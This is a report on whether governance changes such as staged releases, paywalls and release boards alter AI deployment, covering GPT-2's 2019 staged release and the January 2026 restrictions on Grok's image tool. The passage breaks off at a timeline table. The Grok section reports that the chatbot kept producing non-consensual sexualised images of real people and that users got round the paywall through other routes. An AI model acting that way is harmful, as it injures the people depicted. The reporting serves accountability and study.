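# Whether governance changes without technical changes affect how AI is deployed

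## What counts as a structural change, and how its effect can be measured

AI governance covers the rules, offices and procedures through which companies and governments decide how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns the technology itself, as when a developer retrains a model to refuse dangerous requests or puts a filter in front of it. But developers and governments also leave systems unchanged and alter the arrangements around them, for example by making new users wait, giving a committee the power to approve releases, or requiring a yearly audit. There is surprisingly little evidence on whether such changes affect deployment, meaning when a system is released, who can use it and for what.

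Much policy depends on whether governance changes affect how AI is deployed even without technical changes. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that 12 companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, a document on how the company plans to manage the risks of more capable models, and that most risk management in the industry remains voluntary. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm, while acting too early can entrench interventions that do not work.

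The AI cases that follow are OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, the restrictions on Grok's image tool, New York City's audit law for hiring algorithms, developers' published safety commitments, the power to stop a release at OpenAI, and the 2026 rollouts of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The report also covers four reforms outside AI that have better data: risk committees in American banks, surgical checklists, the chemical industry's Responsible Care code, and diversity staff in American firms.

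### Structural and technical changes

A structural change alters who has access to an AI system, who makes decisions about it, or what someone must document, without changing the system or its safeguards. Safeguards are technical measures that limit what users can get from a model, such as refusal training or input and output filters. A technical change alters the model, its safeguards, or the tests used to decide whether to release it.

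*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) draws a similar distinction, listing moderation, refusals and safety fine-tuning under one heading and the type of release under another. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) separates technical control, which is whether anyone is able to monitor, constrain or stop a system, from institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. Stopping a system requires both a working off switch and someone with the authority to use it.

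Structural changes come in three kinds:

- An access rule governs who may use a system and when. A pharmacy that moves a cold remedy behind the counter and sells it only to adults has adopted one; the tablets are the same as before. In AI the usual forms are a waiting period, a list of approved customers or a paywall.
- Decision rights are the formal power to approve, delay or stop a release. A school changes its decision rights when the head teacher, and no longer the class teacher, signs off every trip.
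- A documentation duty obliges someone to audit, report or publish, and does not itself forbid any use. A restaurant that must print calorie counts on its menu may go on selling the same dishes.

A staged release is an access rule that opens a model to more users, or offers larger versions of it, in steps over time. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) explains that the time between steps is for watching for malicious users and researching possible harms. *Structured access* (2022) describes a more permanent arrangement, in which the developer lets people use a model while controlling how they use it.

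Structural and technical changes are often hard to separate in practice. If a new committee orders new tests and a release is then delayed by two months, both the committee and the tests contributed to the delay. Similarly, a staged release gives engineers time to patch the model. The committee deserves some credit for tests that nobody would otherwise have run, but the episode does not show that a structural change works on its own. In such cases, it helps to check whether deployment changed when the rule took effect or only when the technical fix was made.

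### From a rule to a harm

*From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) argues that anyone proposing a governance measure should explain how the harm arises, where in that sequence the measure acts, and what evidence would distinguish between rival explanations. For a structural change, the sequence is roughly as follows.

1. A government or company announces a rule.
2. An organisation adopts it: it appoints the committee, opens the waiting list or commissions the audit.
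3. Somebody makes a different decision from the one they would otherwise have made.
4. Deployment changes. The release comes later, reaches fewer or different users, permits fewer uses, or never happens.
5. Harm changes.

A structural change can lose its effect at any link in the chain. Companies may ignore the rule. A committee may meet every month and approve everything that would have gone ahead without it. A decision that does change the plan may not last. Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, but the model's weights (the file of numbers needed to run it) leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. Deployment can also change without affecting harm, if the people kept out were harmless or if the harmful ones go to a competitor. If, for illustration, each of the four steps between stages had an independent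 70% chance of succeeding, the whole chain would work about 24% of the time.

Access rules affect deployment through fewer steps than the other two kinds of structural change. Once a paywall is up, it can reduce the number of users without any executive changing their mind.

Most of the available evidence is about whether companies have adopted governance structures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for instance, gives the framework of the technology company G42 a score of 90% for having a management-level risk committee and 0% for naming the people who own each risk. These scores don't show whether the committee has ever altered a release. Scholars of corporate social responsibility have had the same problem, and *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) argues that they should move on from studying whether companies carry out their programmes to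 studying how the programmes affect the environment and society.

### Decoupling

Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for the gap between an organisation's formal structure and its day-to-day work. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) calls formal structure "a blueprint for activities". It argues that many organisations adopt formal structures because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as proper, and not, as was conventionally thought, because they coordinate work well. Having these structures brings legitimacy and resources whether or not they help. But general rules fit particular tasks badly, and rules from different sources conflict, so organisations keep the structure while letting the work depart from it.

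In this theory, organisations can decouple without acting in bad faith. Meyer and Rowan stress that staff in decoupled organisations often work hard, and informally, to make things turn out well. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where firms left the response to local units, the gap between policy and practice was sometimes deliberate and sometimes emerged without a plan. *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, by Westphal and Zajac, provides a clearer example of paper policy. It followed large American corporations that announced share buyback programmes in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when outsiders wanted proof that managers were being kept in check. Some firms bought back the shares, while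 others left the programme largely symbolic.

Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations of this type also try to minimise inspection and evaluation (their example is hospitals that avoid data on cure rates). Good data on effects will therefore tend to be missing where decoupling is most likely.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, the organisation does not do what its policy states. In means–ends decoupling, it follows the policy faithfully, but the practice has little to do with the goal. A release board that never meets is an example of policy–practice decoupling. If the board meets every fortnight and reads every report, but the reports concern the wrong risks, the decoupling is means–ends. Bromley and Powell think means–ends decoupling has become the more common and consequential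 kind as outside pressure on organisations to follow their stated policies has grown. They say it leads to increasingly complex internal structures, perpetual reform, and the diversion of resources from core goals.

Both versions of decoupling appear in writing on AI. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) examines AI ethics inside companies and observes that decoupling can start at the bottom, with employees whose mandates are unclear and whose incentives conflict with the policy. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) reports on developers working through the requirements of the EU AI Act. For some requirements, the teams complied solely by writing down what they already did. Policy and practice agreed in these cases, so this was not decoupling, but nothing changed beyond the documentation. Other requirements came closer to decoupling, because the developers saw no clear connection between them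 and the quality of the system and rated their benefits beyond compliance as "negligible".

### Three rival expectations

Sceptics expect new governance structures to have little substance. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) distinguishes governance formalisation, meaning visible committees, policies and job titles, from governance control, meaning the actual ability to determine how a system behaves and where it runs. An advisory committee with no veto adds only to formalisation. The paper also suggests that more regulation can reduce control, because it spreads authority across legal, compliance, ethics and technical departments while outside vendors hold the working knowledge. The paper is conceptual and has no data, so this claim about regulation remains a conjecture, but there is some support for the weaker claim that formal structures can exist without control. *What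 We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies and found that review boards are rare and often lack clear authority, resources or a place in the development process. It warns of "symbolic compliance", in which companies adopt structures that satisfy a regulator but change nothing underneath.

The opposing view is that assigning responsibility leads to substantive changes. Making a particular person responsible for an outcome gives them a reason to budget for tests and the standing to object to a launch, which nobody has otherwise. The review by Deng and colleagues also supports this view. They recommend defined roles, dedicated staff and set routes for raising concerns, because without them the work depends on individual goodwill, and they report that even the prospect of regulation leads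 companies to write policies and hire people. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person responsible for every consequential decision for much the same reason. On this view, the benefits arrive late and often through technical work that the new owner orders, so an early finding of no effect proves little. That is a fair point, but it makes the view hard to refute unless its defenders say how long to wait for an effect.

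A third group expects access rules to work directly, whatever happens inside the organisation. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes a system's availability from people's actual access to it, and holds that who can use a system, and how many people can, affects how one manages harmful use. According to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a small initial user base gives the developer more time to find faults and limits the damage from those it finds late. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a macro-financial model of rapid AI adoption, assumes that mandatory evaluation and staged deployment slow the spread of AI. Limiting who may use a system reduces the number of users almost by definition, but it is unclear whether the excluded users are the ones who would have caused harm, and whether they stay excluded.

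These expectations can each be right about different rules, but they imply different results. If the sceptics are right, adoption should rise while decisions stay the same. If the responsibility view is right, decisions should change after a delay. If the access view is right, the number of users should drop immediately, with an uncertain effect on harm.

### Comparing before and after, and with whom

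The simplest test compares outcomes before and after a change, but other things change too. Suppose a developer makes new users in country A wait a week before they can use an image tool, and in the same month ships a better filter worldwide. If weekly reports of misuse in country A fall from 80 to 50, some of that drop would have happened without the waiting period.

Difference-in-differences deals with this by subtracting the change in an unaffected group. Suppose country B got the new filter and no waiting period, and its reports fell from 70 to 55. Then:

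effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before) = (50 − 80) − (55 − 70) = −30 + 15 = −15

So the waiting period accounts for 15 fewer reports a week, half the naive estimate. This assumes that without the rule, reports would have changed by the same amount in both countries, which is called the parallel trends assumption. Researchers can check whether the trends were parallel in earlier months, but they cannot observe how reports in A would have changed without the rule. The estimate would also be wrong if the filter worked better in A than in B, or if impatient users in A opened accounts in B.

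Two timing problems come up constantly in governance. Organisations tend to adopt rules after an unusually bad month, and ordinary months tend to follow with or without a rule, so a before-and-after comparison can overstate the rule's effect. If companies prepare for a regulation in advance, as Deng and colleagues report, the "before" period already contains part of the effect, so the comparison can understate it.

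Regression discontinuity uses a cutoff instead of a comparison country. If a law required audits only for firms with 500 or more employees, firms with 495 and 505 employees should otherwise be much alike, so a sudden jump in some outcome at the cutoff would be a good estimate of the law's effect. This holds only if firms do not keep their headcount at 499 to avoid the audit and no other law starts at the same size. The result also applies only to firms near the cutoff. The method is close to useless for studying the companies that build the most capable AI models, because there are too few of them to cluster around any cutoff.

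Every such estimate has a margin of error, usually given as a 95% confidence interval, which is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. If the interval around the −15 above ran from −35 to +5, the data would be compatible with both a large fall in misuse and a slight rise. That is a null result, a finding that does not distinguish the effect from zero, but it does not prove that the effect is zero. An interval from −1 to +1 would also be a null result, though a far more informative one, because it would rule out any effect large enough to matter.

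### Why release decisions are hard to study

Suppose a developer stopped 1 of 10 releases in the years before it set up a board with the power to stop them, and 2 of 10 afterwards. The rate doubled, but a difference of one release is too small to show that the board had an effect.

Fisher's exact test, which statisticians use for small counts like these, treats the total of three stops among twenty releases as fixed. It gives the probability of a split at least as unlikely as the observed one if the stops had fallen at random across the two periods. The observed split of one and two is the most even possible, so every possible split is at least as unlikely, and the two-sided p-value is 1.0. The data therefore contain no evidence of a change and hardly any evidence against one, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference (by Newcombe's method) runs from about −24 to +42 percentage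 points.

Even if the developer had stopped none of its 10 earlier releases, 4 stops out of 10 afterwards would give p of about 0.09. Passing the customary 5% level would take 5 stops (p about 0.03), or 7 if the developer had stopped 1 of the earlier 10. A board would therefore have to block at least half of the releases it reviewed for its effect to be statistically significant, and few companies would keep such a board for long. An 80% chance of detecting a true doubling of the stop rate from 10% to 20% would require roughly 200 releases in each period.

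The number of models a board stops is an unreliable measure of its effect, and not only because the numbers are small. Later models are more capable, so a developer might stop more of them even without a board. Outsiders may never learn that a company cancelled a model. If teams take the board seriously, they may fix or withdraw weak proposals before the meeting, so the number of stops could fall as the board's influence grows.

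Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a power to stop that nobody has used or tested as "a claim, not a fact", but they also warn against treating the number of stops as a score. They consider the number of decisions that changed after someone challenged them more informative. These changes include delays, narrower access and extra conditions, so they should be more common than outright stops and give researchers more data. The length of a delay in days is also more informative than a yes or no. Researchers can use these measures only if someone keeps records before the decision and companies agree to publish them.

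Of the 161 AI studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 relied on interviews and two ran controlled experiments. Most concerned older predictive systems, and the review identifies the leading AI laboratories as a gap for future work. For now, the evidence on those laboratories consists mainly of single cases, documented through dated announcements, internal documents that became public and occasional user counts. Banks, hospitals and large employers, by contrast, are far more numerous, and many have reported comparable figures for years.

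## GPT-2 in 2019: a staged release of an unchanged model

GPT-2 is the oldest of the AI cases and the closest to a pure access rule. OpenAI trained this language model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and it could continue an opening sentence with paragraphs of coherent prose. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 but withheld the trained model, citing the risk of malicious use, and published a much smaller version. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) calls this an "experiment in responsible disclosure". Withholding the model departed from normal practice, since AI researchers usually shared their models openly, as *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) pointed out the day after the announcement.

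According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), OpenAI first withheld the full model, then switched in May to publishing larger and larger versions of it, an approach it called "staged release". The versions differ in their number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), which is a rough guide to a model's ability.

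| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Published around the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | A paper on the model |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from larger versions, a basic detector |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A report on the release, a model-sharing agreement |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A stronger detector |

At each step OpenAI published the weights, so users could run the model on their own computers. OpenAI had not trained GPT-2 to refuse requests, and no filter checked prompts or outputs. Users could also fine-tune the model (train it further on text of their choice), and OpenAI could not recall a version once people had downloaded it. The releases differed only in date and model size. The detectors built between releases were technical work, but they help readers recognise GPT-2's text and do not limit what users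 can generate.

OpenAI made one exception to the waiting period. It gave four research groups, at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin, access to the full model so that they could study it before its public release.

### What OpenAI and its partners measured

OpenAI looked for misuse throughout the nine months. When it released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or documentation for doing so and no actual instances. It conceded that it could not be aware of all threats, which is a serious limitation. People were running the model on their own machines, so OpenAI had no record of what they generated and would have had trouble finding a spammer who kept quiet about using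 it.

The Middlebury group fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) to test whether it could be misused, and the resulting models generated propaganda for each. People with some technical skill could therefore turn the model to harmful ends without much difficulty, but the test did not show whether extremists wanted to use it or would have gained much over writing the material themselves.

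The Cornell group studied whether readers believed the text. In its first experiment, respondents read either a *New York Times* story about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship or a GPT-2 continuation of that story's opening, and then rated its credibility. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group found the GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for real articles. According to the study's methodological *Appendix* (2020), the researchers had first discarded the least convincing outputs, those with grammatical errors, wrong titles for officials or sudden changes of subject, to imitate a propagandist who picks the best drafts. The 72% therefore reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. The experiment is also poorly suited to measuring the effect of model size, because the surveys for different sizes ran on different dates and the smallest model received longer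 prompts than some of the others.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, describes a further Cornell survey that compared the model sizes, with about 200 respondents for each. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10 for credibility, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The 0.19-point gap between the last two was not statistically significant. OpenAI said the small gain made it more inclined to release the full model.

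This null result is not very precise. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of, say, 2 points, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −0.2 to +0.6. The full model could therefore have improved on the August version by as much, or nearly as much, as the August version improved on May's. OpenAI could reasonably conclude that the last step added little credibility, but the survey did not establish this.

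Text that people find credible is also not necessarily harmful. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020), the peer-reviewed version of the Cornell work, found that people largely could not tell GPT-2's stories from human ones, but that reading them did little to change anyone's views on policy. Brundage worked for OpenAI, and the company provided early access under a non-disclosure agreement, though Kreps paid for the research herself.

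The work on detectors went less well. In August OpenAI estimated that a detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate in practice, and that existing methods reached the low to mid 90s. In November its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. OpenAI considered this too low to rely on without human judgment and other evidence, such as data about the account that posted the text.

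A detector with 95% accuracy is not accurate enough when few articles are machine-written. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 articles are machine-written, and the detector is wrong about 5% of articles of either kind. It will flag 95 machine-written articles and 495 human ones, so only 16% of the flagged articles will be machine-written. At 99.9% accuracy, the figure is 91%. OpenAI released the full model anyway, so a working detector was never a condition of release.

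### The August replication

OpenAI's control over access also depended on nobody else building an equivalent model. Shortly after the 774-million-parameter version came out in August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published their own replication of the full-size model, including its weights. Both had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues write that the two had no experience in language modelling, and put the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing.

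They followed OpenAI's outline to build the training data, collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, then removing duplicates, very short documents and most non-English text. They adapted their training code from Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, and used the text encoder that OpenAI had published with the small versions of GPT-2. The staged release and the openness of other laboratories had therefore made part of the work easier.

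They report perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so the two models handle ordinary text about equally well. They did not survey readers, so it is unclear whether their model's articles were equally convincing. Google supplied the $50,000 of computing power, which few amateurs would have had. Still, that sum was trivial for a government or a large company, the actors one would worry about most in organised disinformation.

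The two graduates were not the first to replicate GPT-2. OpenAI wrote in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so, none of which had published a full-size model. The chip company NVIDIA had trained a model about five times as large. Such models had stayed out of public hands for six months mostly because the people who could build them had chosen not to publish them. Such an arrangement ends when one capable group disagrees with it, as the two graduates did.

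Gokaslan and Cohen disagreed because they thought withholding GPT-2 deprived defenders of a tool they needed. Large language models were the best available tools for detecting text from similar models. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that the policy did more to slow research on countermeasures than to slow replication.

OpenAI's results partly support him. OpenAI found that larger models' outputs were harder to classify, and that detectors trained on those outputs were more accurate and more robust. But researchers could train detectors without the weights, using the collection of outputs OpenAI had published in May. The argument is stronger for text from fine-tuned models, which a fixed collection of samples does not cover. Only people with the model could study that text. Until August, those were the partners, including the Texas group, which was working on this problem, and the groups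 with private replications. So withholding the weights probably slowed some defensive research, but nobody measured by how much.

The data from the replication was also useful. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that the pair's collection of web text helped Facebook develop its RoBERTa model, on which OpenAI built its November detector. In early 2023 the collection was the most downloaded dataset on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data, with around 1.2 million downloads in February.

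### The argument over publication norms

Many academic language researchers had objected from the start. According to Howard's summary in February, they complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract press coverage. The digital rights group EFF left open whether OpenAI was right to hold the model back, but criticised the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

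Defenders had two main arguments. The more concrete was that the delay gave people time to study the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey from Stanford, says OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to such models. Researchers did carry out the propaganda tests, credibility surveys and detector work during the delay. Much of that research could also have been done after a full release, with more people able to take part, so the benefit of the delay was having some results before the full model became public.

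The Stanford survey also suggests a neutral board to decide who gets early access, partly because researchers may fear losing that access if they publish unflattering results. There is no sign that this happened with GPT-2. But OpenAI chose its partners, and Kreps and McCain co-authored its report on the release, so the problem could have arisen.

The other argument concerns precedent. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could only progress sustainably if developers considered how people might misuse their models before publishing them. On this view, GPT-2 was practice for later models, and it mattered little whether GPT-2 itself was dangerous. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, made the same case to MIT Technology Review, saying that developers of much more powerful systems would need historical examples to draw on and that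 somebody had to create them.

Decent evidence suggests that the episode influenced other developers. Hugging Face decided against releasing the large version of a conversational model based on GPT-2, and the Allen Institute and the University of Washington staged the release of Grover. AI21 Labs, a start-up, limited its public model to the size of the GPT-2 and Grover versions already available. The Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society body, began a project with OpenAI on publication norms. The timing and OpenAI's account suggest that these developers were following OpenAI's lead, although OpenAI had an interest in seeing it that way and some of the developers might have been cautious anyway.

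Even sympathetic observers were lukewarm about the release. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, thought staging had achieved little in this case because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it could be useful as a precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, liked the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Clark later became more careful about using imagined future risks to justify present policy, and Simon Willison (2024) relays his warning against it in a look back at GPT-2.

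### Did the delay reduce harm?

The staged release certainly delayed publication. OpenAI had the full model in February and would ordinarily have published it then, but didn't publish it until November. The public waited about nine months for OpenAI's weights, but only about six for another model of the same size and roughly the same quality, so the last two or three months of the delay can have restricted access very little. By November other developers had also released larger models, as OpenAI acknowledged, but it said it was finishing the process anyway to provide a complete test case.

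The effect on harm is much harder to establish. OpenAI found little misuse, which could mean that the delay worked, that GPT-2 was not much use to spammers and propagandists, or that they used it and OpenAI failed to notice. OpenAI's own remarks offer some support for the second explanation, since it thought misuse would become more likely once text generators were more reliable and coherent.

The staged release is itself a weak test of whether limiting access reduced misuse. If limited access was preventing misuse, some should have appeared when OpenAI released the larger versions in May and August, and OpenAI reported none. But with the count near zero at every stage, a delay had hardly anything to reduce, so comparing the stages can't show whether it had an effect.

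The replication provides slightly better evidence of whether the delay prevented misuse. From late August, anyone could download a model comparable to the one OpenAI was still withholding, yet in early November OpenAI still had no strong evidence of misuse. This suggests that the final stage of the delay prevented little. However, abusers may need longer than ten weeks to adopt a new tool, and OpenAI could have missed misuse of somebody else's model even more easily than misuse of its own.

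A difference-in-differences estimate would need a similar model that its developer released in full from the start, and a consistent count of misuse for both models. No such comparison exists for the first half of 2019, partly because other laboratories followed OpenAI's example, an influence on norms that defenders of the staged release cite as a success.

It is also hard to show that the research changed OpenAI's decisions. In August the company said that a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774-million version, could alter its plan to release the full model within a few months, but neither did. The same post said that the credibility results had made OpenAI generally more cautious about releasing language models, yet it also announced the release of a larger one. Worse findings might have led to a longer delay, but this is difficult to check because OpenAI never said in advance what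 finding would be bad enough.

Most developers of the leading models later stopped publishing weights and offered access through hosted services, where a staged release usually means gradually admitting more customers. By May 2024, as Willison noted, a programmer could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for about $20. The nine months of 2019 are therefore a poor guide to how long a delay would last today, which depends on how quickly open models catch up.

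## Grok's image tool in January 2026: first a paywall, then a filter

Misuse of Grok's image tool was much easier to see than misuse of GPT-2. In early January 2026, users of the social network X were using the tool to generate hundreds of thousands of images a day, many of them sexualised and made from ordinary photos of real people. X restricted the tool twice in a week. On 8–9 January it limited image generation to paying subscribers, an access rule, and on 14 January it announced technical measures against editing real people into revealing clothing. Of the AI cases, this one comes closest to a natural experiment, in which events outside researchers' control change one thing at a time.

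Elon Musk's company xAI makes the Grok chatbot and owns X. On X, anyone could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok's account to alter it, and the account would post the result publicly. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that 95% of posts mentioning the account were replies to other people's posts. People could also use Grok privately through an app and a website, where a "spicy mode" had allowed adult content since August 2025.

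### How many images, and how many were sexualised

Interest in Grok's image tool rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, *New York Times*, 2026) counted the images Grok's account posted, using data from Tweet Binder, which collects posts on X. The count rose from 311,762 in the nine days before Musk's posts to more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, or from about 35,000 a day to about 490,000.

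The *Times* ran two AI models on 525,000 of these images, one to find images containing women and the other to judge whether they were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The newspaper estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, classed 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, or about 65%. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the CCDH scaled this up to about 3 million of 4.6 million images.

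The estimates differ mainly because CCDH and the *Times* counted different things. CCDH included men and children, and its definition covered anyone in underwear or swimwear, while the *Times* counted only women and aimed for a conservative figure. Sampling error explains almost none of the gap, since it is under one percentage point for 20,000 images. An earlier sample supports this explanation. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* found people in minimal attire in 53% of images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Multiplying the two gives about 43%, close to the *Times* figure, although most of that sample dates from before the surge.

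These figures don't measure consent. Particle's *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the prompts or the original photos. CCDH's total therefore includes any pictures that people requested of themselves.

### What the paywall did to volume

By 9 January, the Grok account was answering non-subscribers' image requests with a message that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. Conger and colleagues report that this significantly reduced the number of images but give no percentage. A news report of 9 January carried by LexisNexis (2026) also describes a "noticeable decline" in explicit deepfakes.

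Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, provides the only counts from before and after the paywall. In a 24-hour analysis early that week, she found that the account was posting about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). After the paywall, the figure fell 78% to roughly 1,500, according to The Gentle Light's *X restricts Grok image generation to paid users after backlash*. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from a short news summary that doesn't include the date or duration of her count.

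AI Forensics' data make a fall of roughly 78%, the figure from Oh's counts, more believable. Verified users, most of whom pay for a subscription, made 22% of the account's images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. If unverified users had stopped and verified users had carried on as before, volume would have fallen by 78%. The exact match must be partly luck, since some people probably subscribed to keep using the tool and interest was changing from day to day.

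Oh's 1,500 images an hour made up about 60% of the account's public images, which implies a total of about 60,000 a day. If her figures are right, the account was still producing more images with the paywall in place than the 35,000 a day it had averaged before the surge.

### What the paywall left open

The paywall covered only one route to the tool. Non-subscribers could still use the "edit image" button on pictures uploaded to X, Gold reported for CNN in *After 'Digital Undressing' Criticism, Elon Musk's Grok Limits Some Image Generation*. Tech Brew (2026) reported that people found simple workarounds within hours. The standalone app still generated pictures without a subscription, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). The app's free tier later seems to have closed too, though Calcalist bases this on user complaints on Reddit and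 X.

Anyone willing to pay $8 a month could also carry on as before. Refuge, a British charity for victims of domestic abuse, called this "the monetisation of abuse". It said the paywall might slightly reduce volume and make users easier to trace, but found traceability little comfort because so few cases of intimate image abuse end in conviction. Refuge seems to have underestimated the reduction on the public account. Its estimate could still be right for the tool as a whole, since nobody outside the company counted what people made in private.

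A simple identity separates what a paywall does from what a filter does:

sexualised images = requests × share that ask for sexualised images × share of those granted

Suppose Grok receives 1,000 requests an hour, 60% of them for sexualised images, and grants 90% of those, producing 540 such images. A paywall that blocks 78% of requests cuts this to about 119. A filter that lowers the grant rate to 10% cuts it to 60 without blocking any users. The image count falls sharply in both cases, but after the paywall, a subscriber who asks for such an image still gets it 90% of the time, so Grok's response to a given request has not changed. Oh's counts measure the number of images; measuring the grant rate requires a test with fixed prompts.

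### What the technical measures changed and missed

In a 14 January statement quoted by The Washington Times (2026), X announced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The measures also applied to paying subscribers. X's wording does not make clear whether it had filtered prompts, filtered outputs or changed the model, so "filter" is shorthand here. In *Elon Musk's X says it will sort of crack down*, Gizmodo interpreted the change as covering the Grok account and the Grok tabs on X.

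The account's images did change. AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in about half of the images from 25 December to 1 January and in fewer than 10% of those from 13–14 January. Conger and colleagues found that after the announcement the account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The safeguard seems to have blocked the most notorious request but not similar ones.

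The announced filter may not explain the whole drop, because AI Forensics took its second sample just before the announcement or on the same day. Either the filter was already running or something else had reduced the share. Oh's figure of 60% after the paywall suggests that paying users did not make tamer requests than everyone else, so unannounced safeguards are a more likely cause. Copyleaks' *Follow-Up* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells AI-detection software, reported on 6 January that X already appeared to be limiting certain prompts.

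Reporters who tested the chatbot itself after the announcement got much worse results, according to Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine of them submitted clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts on 14–16 January and 29 of 43 on 27–28 January, according to the fuller text in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined identical or nearly identical requests, so refusing them was technically possible.

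The grant rate fell from 82% to 67% between the two rounds, but the samples are small and the difference is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval (by Newcombe's method) runs from a fall of 31 points to a rise of 3. It is also unclear how many of the 24 unsuccessful attempts were stopped by safeguards. Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven of them. In others it did not respond, gave a generic error or produced a picture of somebody else. Reuters has no results from before 14 January, so its tests can't show whether the filter lowered the chatbot's grant rate, but they do show that the rate was still high two weeks after the announcement.

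AI Forensics also looked at about 2,000 user conversations with Grok, and as of 20 January the overwhelming majority of the content depicted nudity or sexual activity. Some of it appeared to show minors, which AI Forensics reported to French regulators. The conversations show what some people used the private tool for, but not how often it refused requests. They also include legal adult content of the kind that "spicy mode" was built to produce.

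Offlimits, a foundation that combats online sexual abuse, sued xAI and X in a Dutch court. xAI's lawyers argued that stringent safeguards had been in place since 20 January, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch court orders X, Grok to stop AI-generated sexual abuse content* (2026). PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026) reports that the measures xAI listed included the paywall. Offlimits submitted screenshots showing that on 9 March Grok could still make a sexualised video from a photo of a real person. The court found reasonable doubt about the safeguards and on 26 March banned the undressing of Dutch residents without their explicit consent, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of non-compliance, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

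xAI argued that it could not stop all abuse and should not be penalised for malicious users, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). One successful attempt does not reveal how often such attempts succeed, and a good safeguard could fail a test of that kind. But the second Reuters round took place a week after the date xAI gave for its stringent safeguards, and the chatbot still granted about two-thirds of the requests. That is far more than occasional leakage.

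### Testing the inference

The two restrictions were less than a week apart, and much else happened around the same time. The dates below come mostly from AI Forensics' timeline. The date of the first letter to X from Ofcom, the British media regulator, comes from Ofcom (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December | Musk shares the bikini image and requests surge |
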